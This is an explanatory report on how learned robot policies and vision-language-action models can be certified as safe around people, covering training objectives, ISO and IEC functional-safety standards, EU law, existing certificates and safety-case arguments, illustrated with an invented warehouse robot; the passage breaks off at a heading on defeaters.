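# Certifying a learned robot policy as safe around people when it was never trained to recognise a person or a hazard

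## Learned robot policies and what certification attests

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. For decades engineers wrote this function themselves, one task at a time. In a growing number of robots, the policy is now a neural network trained on recordings of people operating the robot, or by trial and error scored with a numerical reward. Such a network contains no written rule that defines a person or lists what can hurt one. Safety certification developed earlier, for equipment whose dangerous parts an engineer could identify and whose protective functions an engineer could test one by one. Certifying a learned robot as safe around people therefore requires working out what anyone can still attest about it, and on what evidence.

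Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, contrast learned policies with the traditional design, in which separate modules handle perception, planning and control. The two designs can be combined. *Open questions in physical ai safety* points out that a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) can serve as the perception module that turns pixels into objects, as the planner, or as an end-to-end policy that maps observations and instructions straight to motor commands. The end-to-end version is harder to assess because it outputs movements and no list of objects. When a perception module outputs such a list, a tester can stand in front of the camera and check whether "person" is on it.

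### One robot with fixed numbers

The running example is an invented wheeled robot with two arms that places totes (open plastic boxes) on warehouse shelves. It is statically stable, meaning that it stays upright with the power off. Its policy was learned from demonstrations in which no person appeared. The tool at the end of each arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s. The robot makes 60 placements an hour, and people enter its zone 4 times an hour. The warehouse company runs 100 of these robots, each for 5,000 hours a year.

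Each year, the robots run for a combined 500,000 hours and make 30 million placements, and people walk into their zones 2 million times. At full speed, a gripper covers 10 cm in a tenth of a second.

### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, starts with an operator who drives the robot through the task by remote control, many times over, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. Training then adjusts the network until it reproduces those commands from those images. Li and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

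$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim D}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\Big)$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, τ is one of them, and l is its instruction, such as "put the tote on the second shelf". At each moment t, o is the robot's observations up to that moment and a is the movement the operator commanded. The policy π, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns a probability to that movement, and the loss falls as that probability rises.

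The objective contains only images, instructions, movements and a probability. It has no term for a person, for the distance to a person or for injury. For example, if the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width σ around a predicted movement μ, the loss at one moment is, up to a constant, ‖a − μ‖²/2σ², which is proportional to the squared distance between the operator's movement a and the prediction. A prediction that is 3 cm off adds the same loss whether the error falls in empty air or reaches somebody's wrist.

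The expectation sign denotes an average over the training distribution, which is the range of situations the data came from, weighted by how often each occurs. A situation with frequency zero contributes nothing to that average. Two policies for the warehouse robot might behave identically in an empty aisle, but when someone leans in to reach the shelf, one stops and the other continues at 1.0 m/s. If the training distribution contains only empty aisles, the two policies have equal losses and training does not favour either.

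*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) argues against the reasonable hope that a policy will be safe if it copies only safe demonstrations. The paper grants that this may hold for simple pick-and-place work. But copying comes with no formal guarantee, more data only brings the policy closer to the demonstrator, and covering unexpected events, such as a human or an animal entering the work area, might take an unreasonable number of demonstrations. Nobody could responsibly record some of those demonstrations, because they would put a living being next to a machine that can injure it. A dataset from an empty warehouse also meets the condition that every demonstration is safe, but only because nobody was there to get hurt.

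Experiments by Tölle and colleagues support this concern for objects. They fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on 300 demonstrations of picking up fruit and balls and putting them in a box. The robot frequently hit the table on the easiest task, and often knocked over obstacles while completing the two harder ones. In a second experiment, they trained another policy, Octo, to play air hockey in simulation and ran 500 episodes at each of several checkpoints. Its scoring rate rose with training, but it kept breaching its safety limits.

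Other studies report the same gap at larger scale. In simulation, Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, recorded collisions in 65.62% of trials with moving hazards before adding any protection. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, found that π0.5, the successor to π0, avoided collisions in only 23.1% of trials on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with obstacles. None of these trials measured collisions with people, and the benchmarks are deliberately cluttered, so the percentages do not transfer to a warehouse aisle. They do show that a competent policy does not automatically avoid collisions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) concludes more generally that even a policy that matches its demonstrations well cannot guarantee safe execution.

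### Learning by reward

In reinforcement learning the robot, usually a simulated one, tries movements and receives a numerical reward after each. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total, E(Σ γᵗ rₜ), where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A tote robot might get +1 for each tote it puts on the right shelf. If the simulator contains no people, or the reward has no entry for touching one, then this objective, like the imitation loss, does not account for people.

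An engineer can add hazards to the training objective. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes *SafeVLA* as assigning a cost to physically hazardous behaviour and maximising task reward while keeping the accumulated cost under a threshold. This is an improvement, but the cost covers only the hazards that somebody thought of, and the threshold normally applies to an average over many runs, so a rare run can still exceed it. *VLSA* (2025) similarly argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, a penalty to trade against reward, so behaviour in use still depends on a network's probabilistic output and no explicit mechanism enforces a boundary.

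### What a vision-language-action model adds

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. Li and colleagues divide it into a visual encoder, which turns images into numerical features; a language backbone, which combines those features with the instruction; and an action decoder, which produces the motor commands. Developers first train the encoder and backbone on image-text pairs, web text and video captions, then fine-tune the model on robot demonstrations with an imitation loss. The best-known collection of demonstrations, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million from 22 kinds of robot.

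*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes a popular recipe for joining the stages, which can be surprisingly simple. Developers take a pretrained vision-language model, pick out the least-used tokens in its vocabulary (tokens are the word fragments such a model reads and writes), and retrain the model to output those tokens as movements. Many VLAs also output a chunk, which is a series of several future movements based on a single observation. Someone who steps in just after that observation cannot affect the policy's commands until the next one.

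A policy pretrained on web data may have learned to represent people even if its robot demonstrations contained none. Web images include many captioned pictures of people, and developers typically freeze the visual encoder or adjust it only lightly during robot training to keep what it learned from the web. If the warehouse robot's policy is a VLA, it may therefore have an internal pattern of activity that stands for "person". But the fine-tuning loss measured only how closely the policy matched the operator's movements, so training on data without people did not teach it to slow down or move away when that pattern is active. The pattern may still make the arm hesitate or swerve, or it may have no effect. Training did not select for any of these outcomes.

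Evidence on how such internal knowledge relates to movement is recent. The Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose founders had earlier studied the internals of VLAs, reports that representations of meaning survive fine-tuning, but that how they combine with the new vocabulary of movements remains poorly understood. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was also visible and within reach. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the old object in 80.8% of trials and for the newly named one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, another VLA, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to the networks' internal activity, recovered the newly named object with high accuracy, so the networks contained information that usually did not determine the movement. The instruction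 still affected behaviour, since replacing it with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on one set of simulated tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%.

Jiang and colleagues studied objects, so applying their result to people is an inference. If anything, people seem to be the harder case, because fine-tuning in the study had at least paired instructions with movements.

*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, reports that developers typically clip a VLA's outputs to a permitted range and limit their rate to prevent fast motions. These limits cap the force of a collision but do not make one less likely. The review also warns that a VLA does not inherently capture even the need to keep a robot's own two arms from hitting each other, and that avoidance learned from demonstrations may fail in new configurations.

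### Three meanings of "never trained to recognise a person"

People use the phrase for three different situations, and a safety argument goes wrong quickly if it mixes them up.

The simplest case is that the training data contained no people, as with the warehouse robot. Its demonstrations provide no evidence about what it does when someone appears, and neither does a record of flawless placements in an empty aisle.

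Training data can also include people whom nobody marked as something to avoid. Suppose operators recorded demonstrations in a busy hall, with colleagues walking past in the background. Under the imitation loss, only the operator's movements could mark those colleagues as something to avoid. If the operator slowed down or pulled the arm back when a colleague came near, the policy would copy that. If the colleagues always kept behind a line and the operator always carried on, the data would pair "person in view" with "full speed", and the policy could learn that pairing. An assessor who hears that "the training set includes thousands of images of people" should ask how the arm was moving when those images were recorded.

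In the last situation, developers have trained or built in avoidance, but nobody has safety-rated it. It is no longer literally true that the policy was never trained to recognise a person or a hazard, but the certification problem is much the same. Google DeepMind describes the safeguards around its Gemini Robotics models in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*. It writes that the models can detect humans entering their operating area and are designed to stop work when that happens, but that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The robot may stop nearly every time, but Google DeepMind gives no upper limit on how often it fails to stop.

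*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the July 2026 reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can safely stop a robot if someone comes too close. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes tests in which the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and had it resume work once the area was clear. ER 2 plans and supervises while a separate VLA controls the movements, so in this design different networks detect people and move the robot. By November, Gemini Robotics 2.5 was steering robots around people in real time, and NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* reports Google's figure of a 43% gain in safe task completion near people.

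A gain of 43% is relative, however, and a rating needs an absolute failure rate. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper behind the ASIMOV-2.0 safety benchmark, lists remaining gaps in the models' performance and says that closing them will enable AI systems to meet functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports from the same benchmark that no leading model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept its violations of a robot's physical limits below 30% when it had to reason about the body, the physics and the images together. Google has since reported better results. Better results would not remove another limit that *ARC* identifies, which is that a benchmark validates a model under test conditions but does not certify a system or settle what a given robot may do at a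 given site.

### Hazards, failure rates and what a certificate covers

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm, a falling load or a hot liquid. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, so the warehouse robot's arm poses a much greater risk in a crowded aisle at noon than in a deserted one at night, although the hazard is the same. A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase risk, such as stopping when someone comes near. A function is safety-rated if engineers designed and assessed it to a functional-safety standard, with a stated limit on dangerous failures, which are those that leave the function unable to protect people. A scanner fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count as a dangerous failure.

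ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a (weakest) to e (strongest). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The right-hand column below shows that range as dangerous failures per year across the example fleet, which runs 500,000 hours a year, assuming each robot has one such function.

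| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 5 to 50 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 to 5 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 to 0.05 |

At PL d, then, the whole fleet should see one dangerous failure of the function every 2 to 20 years.

Published results for learned robots come in other units. Robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 assembled car parts in Mercedes-Benz plants with a 96% success rate, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Neither figure converts into a performance level, because most botched movements hurt nobody. For a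 fairer comparison, suppose the warehouse robot's network were itself the safety function and stopped the robot on 99 of every 100 occasions when somebody entered the zone. With 4 entries an hour it would miss 0.04 an hour. That is 40,000 times the upper limit of PL d. To get under the limit it could miss no more than one entry in 4 million, which for the fleet is two years of people walking in. (The comparison is rough, since a performance level counts failures of the function whether or not anyone is there at the time.)

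This is why manufacturers put rated safety functions outside the learned policy. Agility Robotics added a programmable safety controller with PL d functions to its humanoid Digit, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The rating covers only those functions, not whatever software chooses Digit's next step. It also does not show that the specification is right, so if engineers set the stopping distance too short, a PL d function will reliably stop the robot too late.

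A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The validated envelope is the range of places, tasks, people and sensor conditions for which somebody gathered that evidence. For a learned robot, it is important to distinguish this envelope from the training distribution. The warehouse robot's validated envelope can include people even though its training distribution does not, provided that someone has shown, with people present, that its protections work whatever the policy commands.

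A certificate attests that a named function or product meets a named standard within stated limits of use, which is narrower than attesting that the robot is safe. For the warehouse robot, it might cover the protective stop, which a safety function triggers when a sensor detects someone in the zone. The stop might be certified to PL d under ISO 13849-1, for this model on a level indoor floor at tool speeds up to 1.0 m/s. Such a certificate could be sound even if the policy cannot represent a person at all. It would not attest that the policy recognises people, behaves sensibly among them, or will move the same way in the next software version. It would also leave some hazards uncovered. For example, if the policy sets a tote down with a third of its base over the shelf's edge, the tote could fall on a picker an hour later, when the robot is four aisles away, even though the protective stop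 works exactly as certified.

The limits of use also determine who has to do the remaining work. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a blog post, interprets the current industrial robot standard as treating safety as a property of the application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place, because only an application is specific enough to test and confirm. Model developers assign responsibility in a similar way. Google DeepMind, for example, tells prospective testers that it has not tried its models on every make of robot and that using them safely is the tester's responsibility. Whoever installs the policy in the warehouse robot and puts that robot to work in the aisle is therefore responsible for the safety case.

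## What standards and law require before a robot works near people

A safety standard is a technical agreement among manufacturers, users, test houses and regulators. Following it is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that companies have little choice once a customer or regulator asks for certification. The European Union ties standards more closely to law. EU law sets broad essential requirements, such as protecting people from moving parts, and standards supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a machine that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

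### The robot and its job: ISO 10218

The integrator who puts the tote robot to work in the warehouse first encounters ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both parts in early 2025. Part 1, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), treats a robot by itself as "partly completed machinery", because an arm without a gripper or a job has no specific use yet. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished application, including the robot, workpieces, task program and supporting machinery.

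The standard is divided this way because the hazards depend on the application. An arm might carry a large box of paper tissues or a small hot metal bolt (both are ISO's examples), and an assessor can't tell which by inspecting the arm alone. ISO therefore considers a complete list of hazards impossible and starts from a risk assessment of the particular application. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", because ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative. A supplier who advertises a robot as safe around people is making a claim that, under the standard, only someone who knows the job and where it will be done can make.

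After the risk assessment, the integrator sets the required performance of each safety function and verifies that the function achieves it. For the tote robot, these functions would include the protective stop, speed-limit monitoring, and the interlock that prevents a restart while somebody is in the zone. Part 1 also has a mandatory annex on measuring how long a robot takes to stop and how far it travels before stopping. An engineer can do all of this without knowing how a learned policy chooses the robot's movements.

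The task program is harder to assess. In a conventional cell, it is a list of positions and speeds that an engineer can read, replay and measure. In the tote robot, the policy replaces that list, and in a robot driven by a VLA, the policy and the operator's typed instruction replace it together. If a shift leader tells such a robot to fetch a box cutter, the arm carries a different workpiece along a different path. On a plain reading of Part 2, that is a different application and needs its own risk assessment. An integrator can avoid reassessing every instruction by restricting the robot to a fixed list. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026), a comparison on a trade site, describes ISO 10218 as not covering AI training.

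ISO 10218 also leaves part of the tote robot uncovered. Part 2 excludes the hazards of mobility for an arm on a mobile platform, and the European annex to Part 1 marks the legal requirements on mobility as "Not covered". ISO 10218 therefore covers the arms, while the driving needs another standard, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks. The integrator has to assess the combination. An arm that stays extended while the base turns can sweep through an aisle that neither separate assessment covered, even if the base is safe as a vehicle, with scanners protecting the area just around its wheels, and the arm is safe while the base stands still.

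Part 2 also excludes places that the public or non-working adults can enter. A safety case that relies on Part 2 would cover the pickers in the aisle but not a school group on a tour.

European standards bodies approved Part 1 without changes in January 2025, and countries have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards. Part 1's annex on European law still refers to the Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation will soon replace.

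### Why the functional-safety standards want written requirements

For safety functions, ISO 10218-2 draws on the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels (PLs), and on International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards, including IEC 61508. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead. SIL 2 covers the same range of dangerous failures per hour as PL d.

Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from component data because relay contacts weld shut and power supplies burn out more or less at random. Design mistakes cause systematic failures, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines, following IEC 61508, as failures with a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can remove. If a programmer types "greater than" where "less than" belongs,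 the stop fails every time that condition arises, and a backup controller running the same program fails with it. Component data does not give the probability of such a mistake.

The standards therefore control systematic failures by governing how engineers work. For the tote robot, an engineer would first write a requirement, for example that the arms must stop within a stated time whenever the scanner detects someone in the protective zone. Programmers then design software to meet that requirement, write code for each part of the design, and test the code against the design and the finished function against the requirement. An assessor can trace the requirement to particular lines of code and their tests, or check which requirement any line of code serves. A line that serves no requirement is a warning sign, because it may make the machine do something nobody asked for.

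A learned policy breaks this chain in several places, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists the difficulties. No specification exists before training starts, because the demonstrations stand in for one. Nobody can isolate one behaviour, because the parameters that make the tote robot turn its wrist also affect what it does when a hand appears. An engineer who retrains it to grip better therefore has to retest everything. Tests cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, behaviour is hard to predict, and conditions change over time.

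An assessor wants a reason to expect the right output on inputs nobody has tried. In conventional software, much of that reason comes from the chain linking requirements to code. A developer might argue that a trained network, once frozen, is deterministic software like any other, since it will usually produce the same movement given exactly the same images and random seed. But that repeatability helps only with inputs that have already been tried.

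### Robots in homes and robots that can fall over

ISO 13482 covers service robots. ISO wrote the 2014 edition for personal care robots, and that edition was still current in June 2026, when the final draft of its replacement was awaiting formal approval. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to personal and commercial uses and takes physical contact between robots and people into account. It excludes industrial and medical robots. BSI says the revision was needed because the market has grown since 2014 to include many types of robot, each with its own sources of hazard.

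The tote robot's evidence therefore does not automatically apply to a household robot. ISO 10218 assumes working adults, while a household robot's users include children, visitors and people who have never read an instruction manual. Robot Today adds that ISO 13482 was not designed for two-legged walking or AI-driven decisions, so applying it to a humanoid involves a lot of interpretation.

Robots that balance actively need another standard, because they depend on power to stay upright. ISO's robotics committee is writing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. It covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots on industrial premises, but not in homes, and leaves their integration into particular jobs to a future Part 2.

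The title avoids the word "humanoid". Franklin told ZDNet Korea that the industry struggles to agree on a definition because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, so the committee grouped robots by whether they can fall when the power fails. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the draft. Their 36-month schedule began in May 2025, and publication should follow around May 2028. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* also gives mid-2028. Robot Today's earlier estimate of 2026 or 2027 is out of date.

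While they wait for ISO 25785-1, manufacturers can work from general standards or keep people away. Mint reports that Agility Robotics' humanoids already work in an auto-parts factory, inside a Plexiglas cage. The tote robot stays upright with the power off, so its integrator does not have to wait for the new standard.

### AI inside and outside a safety function

TR 5469, which appeared in January 2024, is where ISO and the IEC address AI in safety functions most directly. As a technical report it gives information and sets no requirements, so a robot cannot strictly conform to it. It distinguishes three uses of AI:

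- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that spots people in camera images and triggers the tote robot's stop.
- Conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot whatever the policy commands.
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions, such as a model that drafts code for the safety controller.

It then grades each use from A to D by its effect on safety. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the tote robot.

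| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network decides from images whether to stop the arms |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A network flags a dirty scanner window and a technician decides what to do |
| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can decide automatically | A model helps to write the code that triggers the stop |
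| B2 | A development tool only, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model helps to write the code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A policy reaches towards people and so triggers the stop more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation and control to rule out any effect on it | A policy runs on a separate computer and has no way to impair the stop |

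Many developers would put their policy at level D, but the tote robot shows why that needs proof. Separate computers and power supplies help, but the policy can still interfere with the safety function if it can hold a tote where it blocks the safety scanner's view. Even when the view is clear, the policy affects how likely a person is to be hurt if the stop fails. People enter the zone 4 times an hour, so after an unnoticed failure the next person arrives in about 15 minutes on average. That person may be safer if the policy tends to pull the robot's arms in than if it tends to reach out. Level C therefore seems a more honest starting point until the developer can demonstrate level D.

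The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Those standards do not fully suffice for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology must have and find methods that give enough evidence of them. For Class III, nobody knows of such properties and methods. Neural networks can fall into different classes. A small network that detects people from a fixed camera, with a defined task and a large test set, might qualify as Class II. A VLA expected to keep people safe in any room, under any instruction, looks much more like Class III at present.

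ISO/IEC also warn that a model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases, and that adding more common examples can steer it further from rare but real ones. The tote robot was trained without people, so ten thousand more demonstrations in an empty aisle could leave it no better prepared for a person, and possibly worse. A model that keeps learning in use causes a different problem, because its behaviour moves away from what was tested.

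A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed to succeed TR 5469. Part 1 will cover the same three uses but set requirements where TR 5469 gave descriptions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. BSI describes the series as applying to all AI technologies, with specific detail on machine learning. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October the German testing company TÜV SÜD still described the series as under development. Applicants can use the drafts for planning but should not present them as a settled standard.

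### What EU law requires

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves before selling them, but products listed in Part A of Annex I need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Two entries on that list concern machine learning. The first covers safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The second covers machinery with such systems built in, but only those systems need the notified body's assessment.

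The words "self-evolving" leave room for argument. A network that the manufacturer freezes before sale does not evolve in use, so one could read the entries as covering only systems that go on learning. On the other reading, behaviour that evolved during training is enough. A manufacturer who stakes a launch date on the narrower reading takes a legal risk, so a learned person detector is worth discussing with a notified body early. The assessment itself may take some inventing. TÜV SÜD writes that few established procedures produce test results for AI that are statistically valid, reproducible and traceable enough to use. (It was announcing a partnership with QuantPi, a company that sells such testing.)

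A policy that performs no safety function falls under neither entry. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The tote robot's policy puts boxes on shelves, while the scanner and its stop protect people, so no notified body has to examine the policy. The rest of the regulation still applies to the robot as a machine. Annex III requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer has to address the hazards of an arm moved by a network, whether or not a frozen policy counts as self-evolving.

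These rules give manufacturers a reason not to claim learned avoidance as a safety function. If the risk assessment relies on the policy to slow down near people, the policy becomes a safety function and needs a performance level, and probably assessment by a notified body. It needs neither if the assessment doesn't rely on that behaviour. This is mostly good, because it encourages manufacturers to protect people with functions that engineers know how to rate. But workers may come to rely on the learned avoidance anyway. A picker who has watched the robot arms swerve around people for six months will probably stand closer to the arms.

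Standards do not yet fully reflect the change in law. The European annex to ISO 10218-1 maps its clauses to the 2006 directive, so a builder cannot assume that it also covers the requirements the regulation adds. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, already lists the revision of ISO 13482 under both the directive and the regulation.

The 2024 text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes a machine's AI as high-risk if it is a safety component (or is itself the product) and the machine needs third-party assessment under product law. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose malfunction endangers people, which could well describe a policy that moves an arm at 1.0 m/s. The tote robot's policy stays out of the high-risk class only because nothing in the robot needs assessment by a notified body. If the manufacturer adds a learned person detector, the classification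 has to be checked again. The Act also has a list of sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including employment. The employment entries concern decisions such as whom to hire, so they don't cover putting totes on shelves, although Robot Today expects humanoids to count as high-risk under this list.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. A manufacturer with a learned safety component should use the amended text for both the dates and the division of duties between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Guidance from before July 2026, including Robot Today's, gives the old dates.

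### The United States and China

A3 published the American version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, in October 2025. Robot Today says it adopts both ISO parts with North American additions, and mentions a separate guidance document, TR R15.108, on the hazards of legged robots. Federal workplace-safety law has no standard specific to robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and a consensus standard such as R15.06 is useful evidence of which hazards the industry recognises. So the warehouse company would do much the same risk assessment in Ohio as in Germany, but the robot would not need the EU's formal assessment before going on sale.

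China has gone further in writing standards specifically for humanoids. In February 2026 its industry ministry presented HEIS, a six-part system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body). According to Robot Today, one part covers VLAs and their training data, and another grades a robot's intelligence on five levels. The grade stays the same wherever the robot works, whereas ISO's standards focus on the application. The grade may help a buyer compare products, but it sets no limit on dangerous failures and cannot account for the conditions in a particular workplace.

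The ministry later proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the proposal covers privacy, accountability and emotional dependence on robots. The reported provisions include explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact but do not address collisions or stopping distances.

### What existing certificates cover

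In September 2026 TÜV Rheinland, another German testing company, announced certificates for several Chinese robot makers at a trade fair in Berlin. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products* (2026) summarises the announcement in English. AgiBot's humanoid A3 Ultra received certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, and one under the EU's rules for radio equipment. The summary does not mention a learned policy. A buyer should ask which functions the functional-safety certificate covers, and at what performance level.

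Other certificates cover less than their headlines suggest. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which can move at up to 10 m/s, had become the first fenceless high-speed industrial arm certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849. The certifier, SGS Fimko, assessed it against ISO 10218-1, and the company says all its safety features are rated PL d. This is a substantial achievement for the arm and its built-in detection of approaching objects. But Part 1 covers the robot before it is given a task, so a customer who fits a blade to the arm must still complete the assessment under Part 2, despite the company's phrase "Safe-out-of-the-box". In the same month, SGS (2026) awarded the robot maker Dobot a verification against ISO 10218-1:2025 that covered only the cybersecurity requirements.

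The chip maker NVIDIA runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which is accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. A robot maker can ask the lab to check that it has correctly integrated NVIDIA's safety hardware and software and met the requirements for AI safety and cybersecurity. NVIDIA's experts compare the product with elements that have already passed an assessment, then issue an inspection certificate and a report. The robot maker takes these to an outside agency, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the whole system. Agility is using the lab to inspect the safety software, AI components and cybersecurity of its humanoid robot Digit.

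Reusing earlier assessments saves work, but NVIDIA is inspecting the use of its own products, so the outside agency's decision matters most. The laboratory also mainly inspects the protection around a robot. In NVIDIA's published example, a forklift loads trailers while cameras on the building feed a network that detects people but does not drive the forklift. When the network detects nobody in the loading area, a separate safety processor temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety system so that it can work at full speed. The network is part of a safety function, at level A1 in TR 5469, because if it misses a worker, the forklift runs with its own protection off. TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, which is less than certifying an installed system.

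None of these certificates covers a learned policy's own behaviour, such as how it moves the robot's arms when someone reaches across them. A certificate that does may exist unannounced, and certifiers are moving towards offering one. SGS-TÜV Saar, a German branch of SGS, offers to assess humanoids for unpredictable movements and for collisions caused by poor detection of people. It says there are no harmonised safety standards for humanoids, and it works from ISO 12100 (the general standard for risk assessment of machinery), IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. It also offers AI certification to TS 22440, which was still a draft in October 2026, so a customer should ask which version the assessors used.

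## Choosing what the safety case rests on

No certificate covers the policy's own behaviour, so whoever writes the tote robot's safety case has to decide early how much of the argument will depend on that behaviour. That decision determines which evidence to collect, and reversing it late means collecting most of the evidence again.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. People tend to leave out the argument. For example, if a measurement shows that the arms stop within 12 cm, the case can conclude that nobody gets hit only if it also claims that the scanner triggers the stop while the person is still more than 12 cm away.

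Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and circles hold solutions, which are references to evidence. Rounded boxes hold the context in which a claim holds, and ovals hold its assumptions. The table below shows part of an argument in this form, covering one hazard of the tote robot.

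| Element | Text | Connects to |
|---|---|---|
| G1 (goal) | The risk of the arms striking someone in the aisle is acceptably low | S1 |
| C1 (context) | Working adults, level indoor floor, tool speed up to 1.0 m/s | G1 |
| A1 (assumption) | The hazard analysis has found every way in which the arms can strike someone | G1 |
| S1 (strategy) | Argue that the arms stop before anyone comes within reach, whatever the policy commands | G2, G3, G4 |
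| G2 (goal) | The scanner detects anyone who enters the protective zone | Sn1 |
| G3 (goal) | After a detection, the arms stop before the person can reach them | Sn2 |
| G4 (goal) | The policy cannot delay, override or obstruct the stop | None yet |
| Sn1 (solution) | Detection tests and the PL d assessment of the scanner and stop | |
| Sn2 (solution) | Stopping times and distances, measured at 1.0 m/s with the heaviest tote | |

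G4 has no evidence yet, so a GSN drawing would mark it with a small diamond, the sign for an undeveloped claim. The decision about the policy is in S1. If the builder had written "argue that the policy keeps the arms away from people" there, G1 could have kept the same wording, but Sn1 and Sn2 would have been almost irrelevant to G1.

### Defeaters

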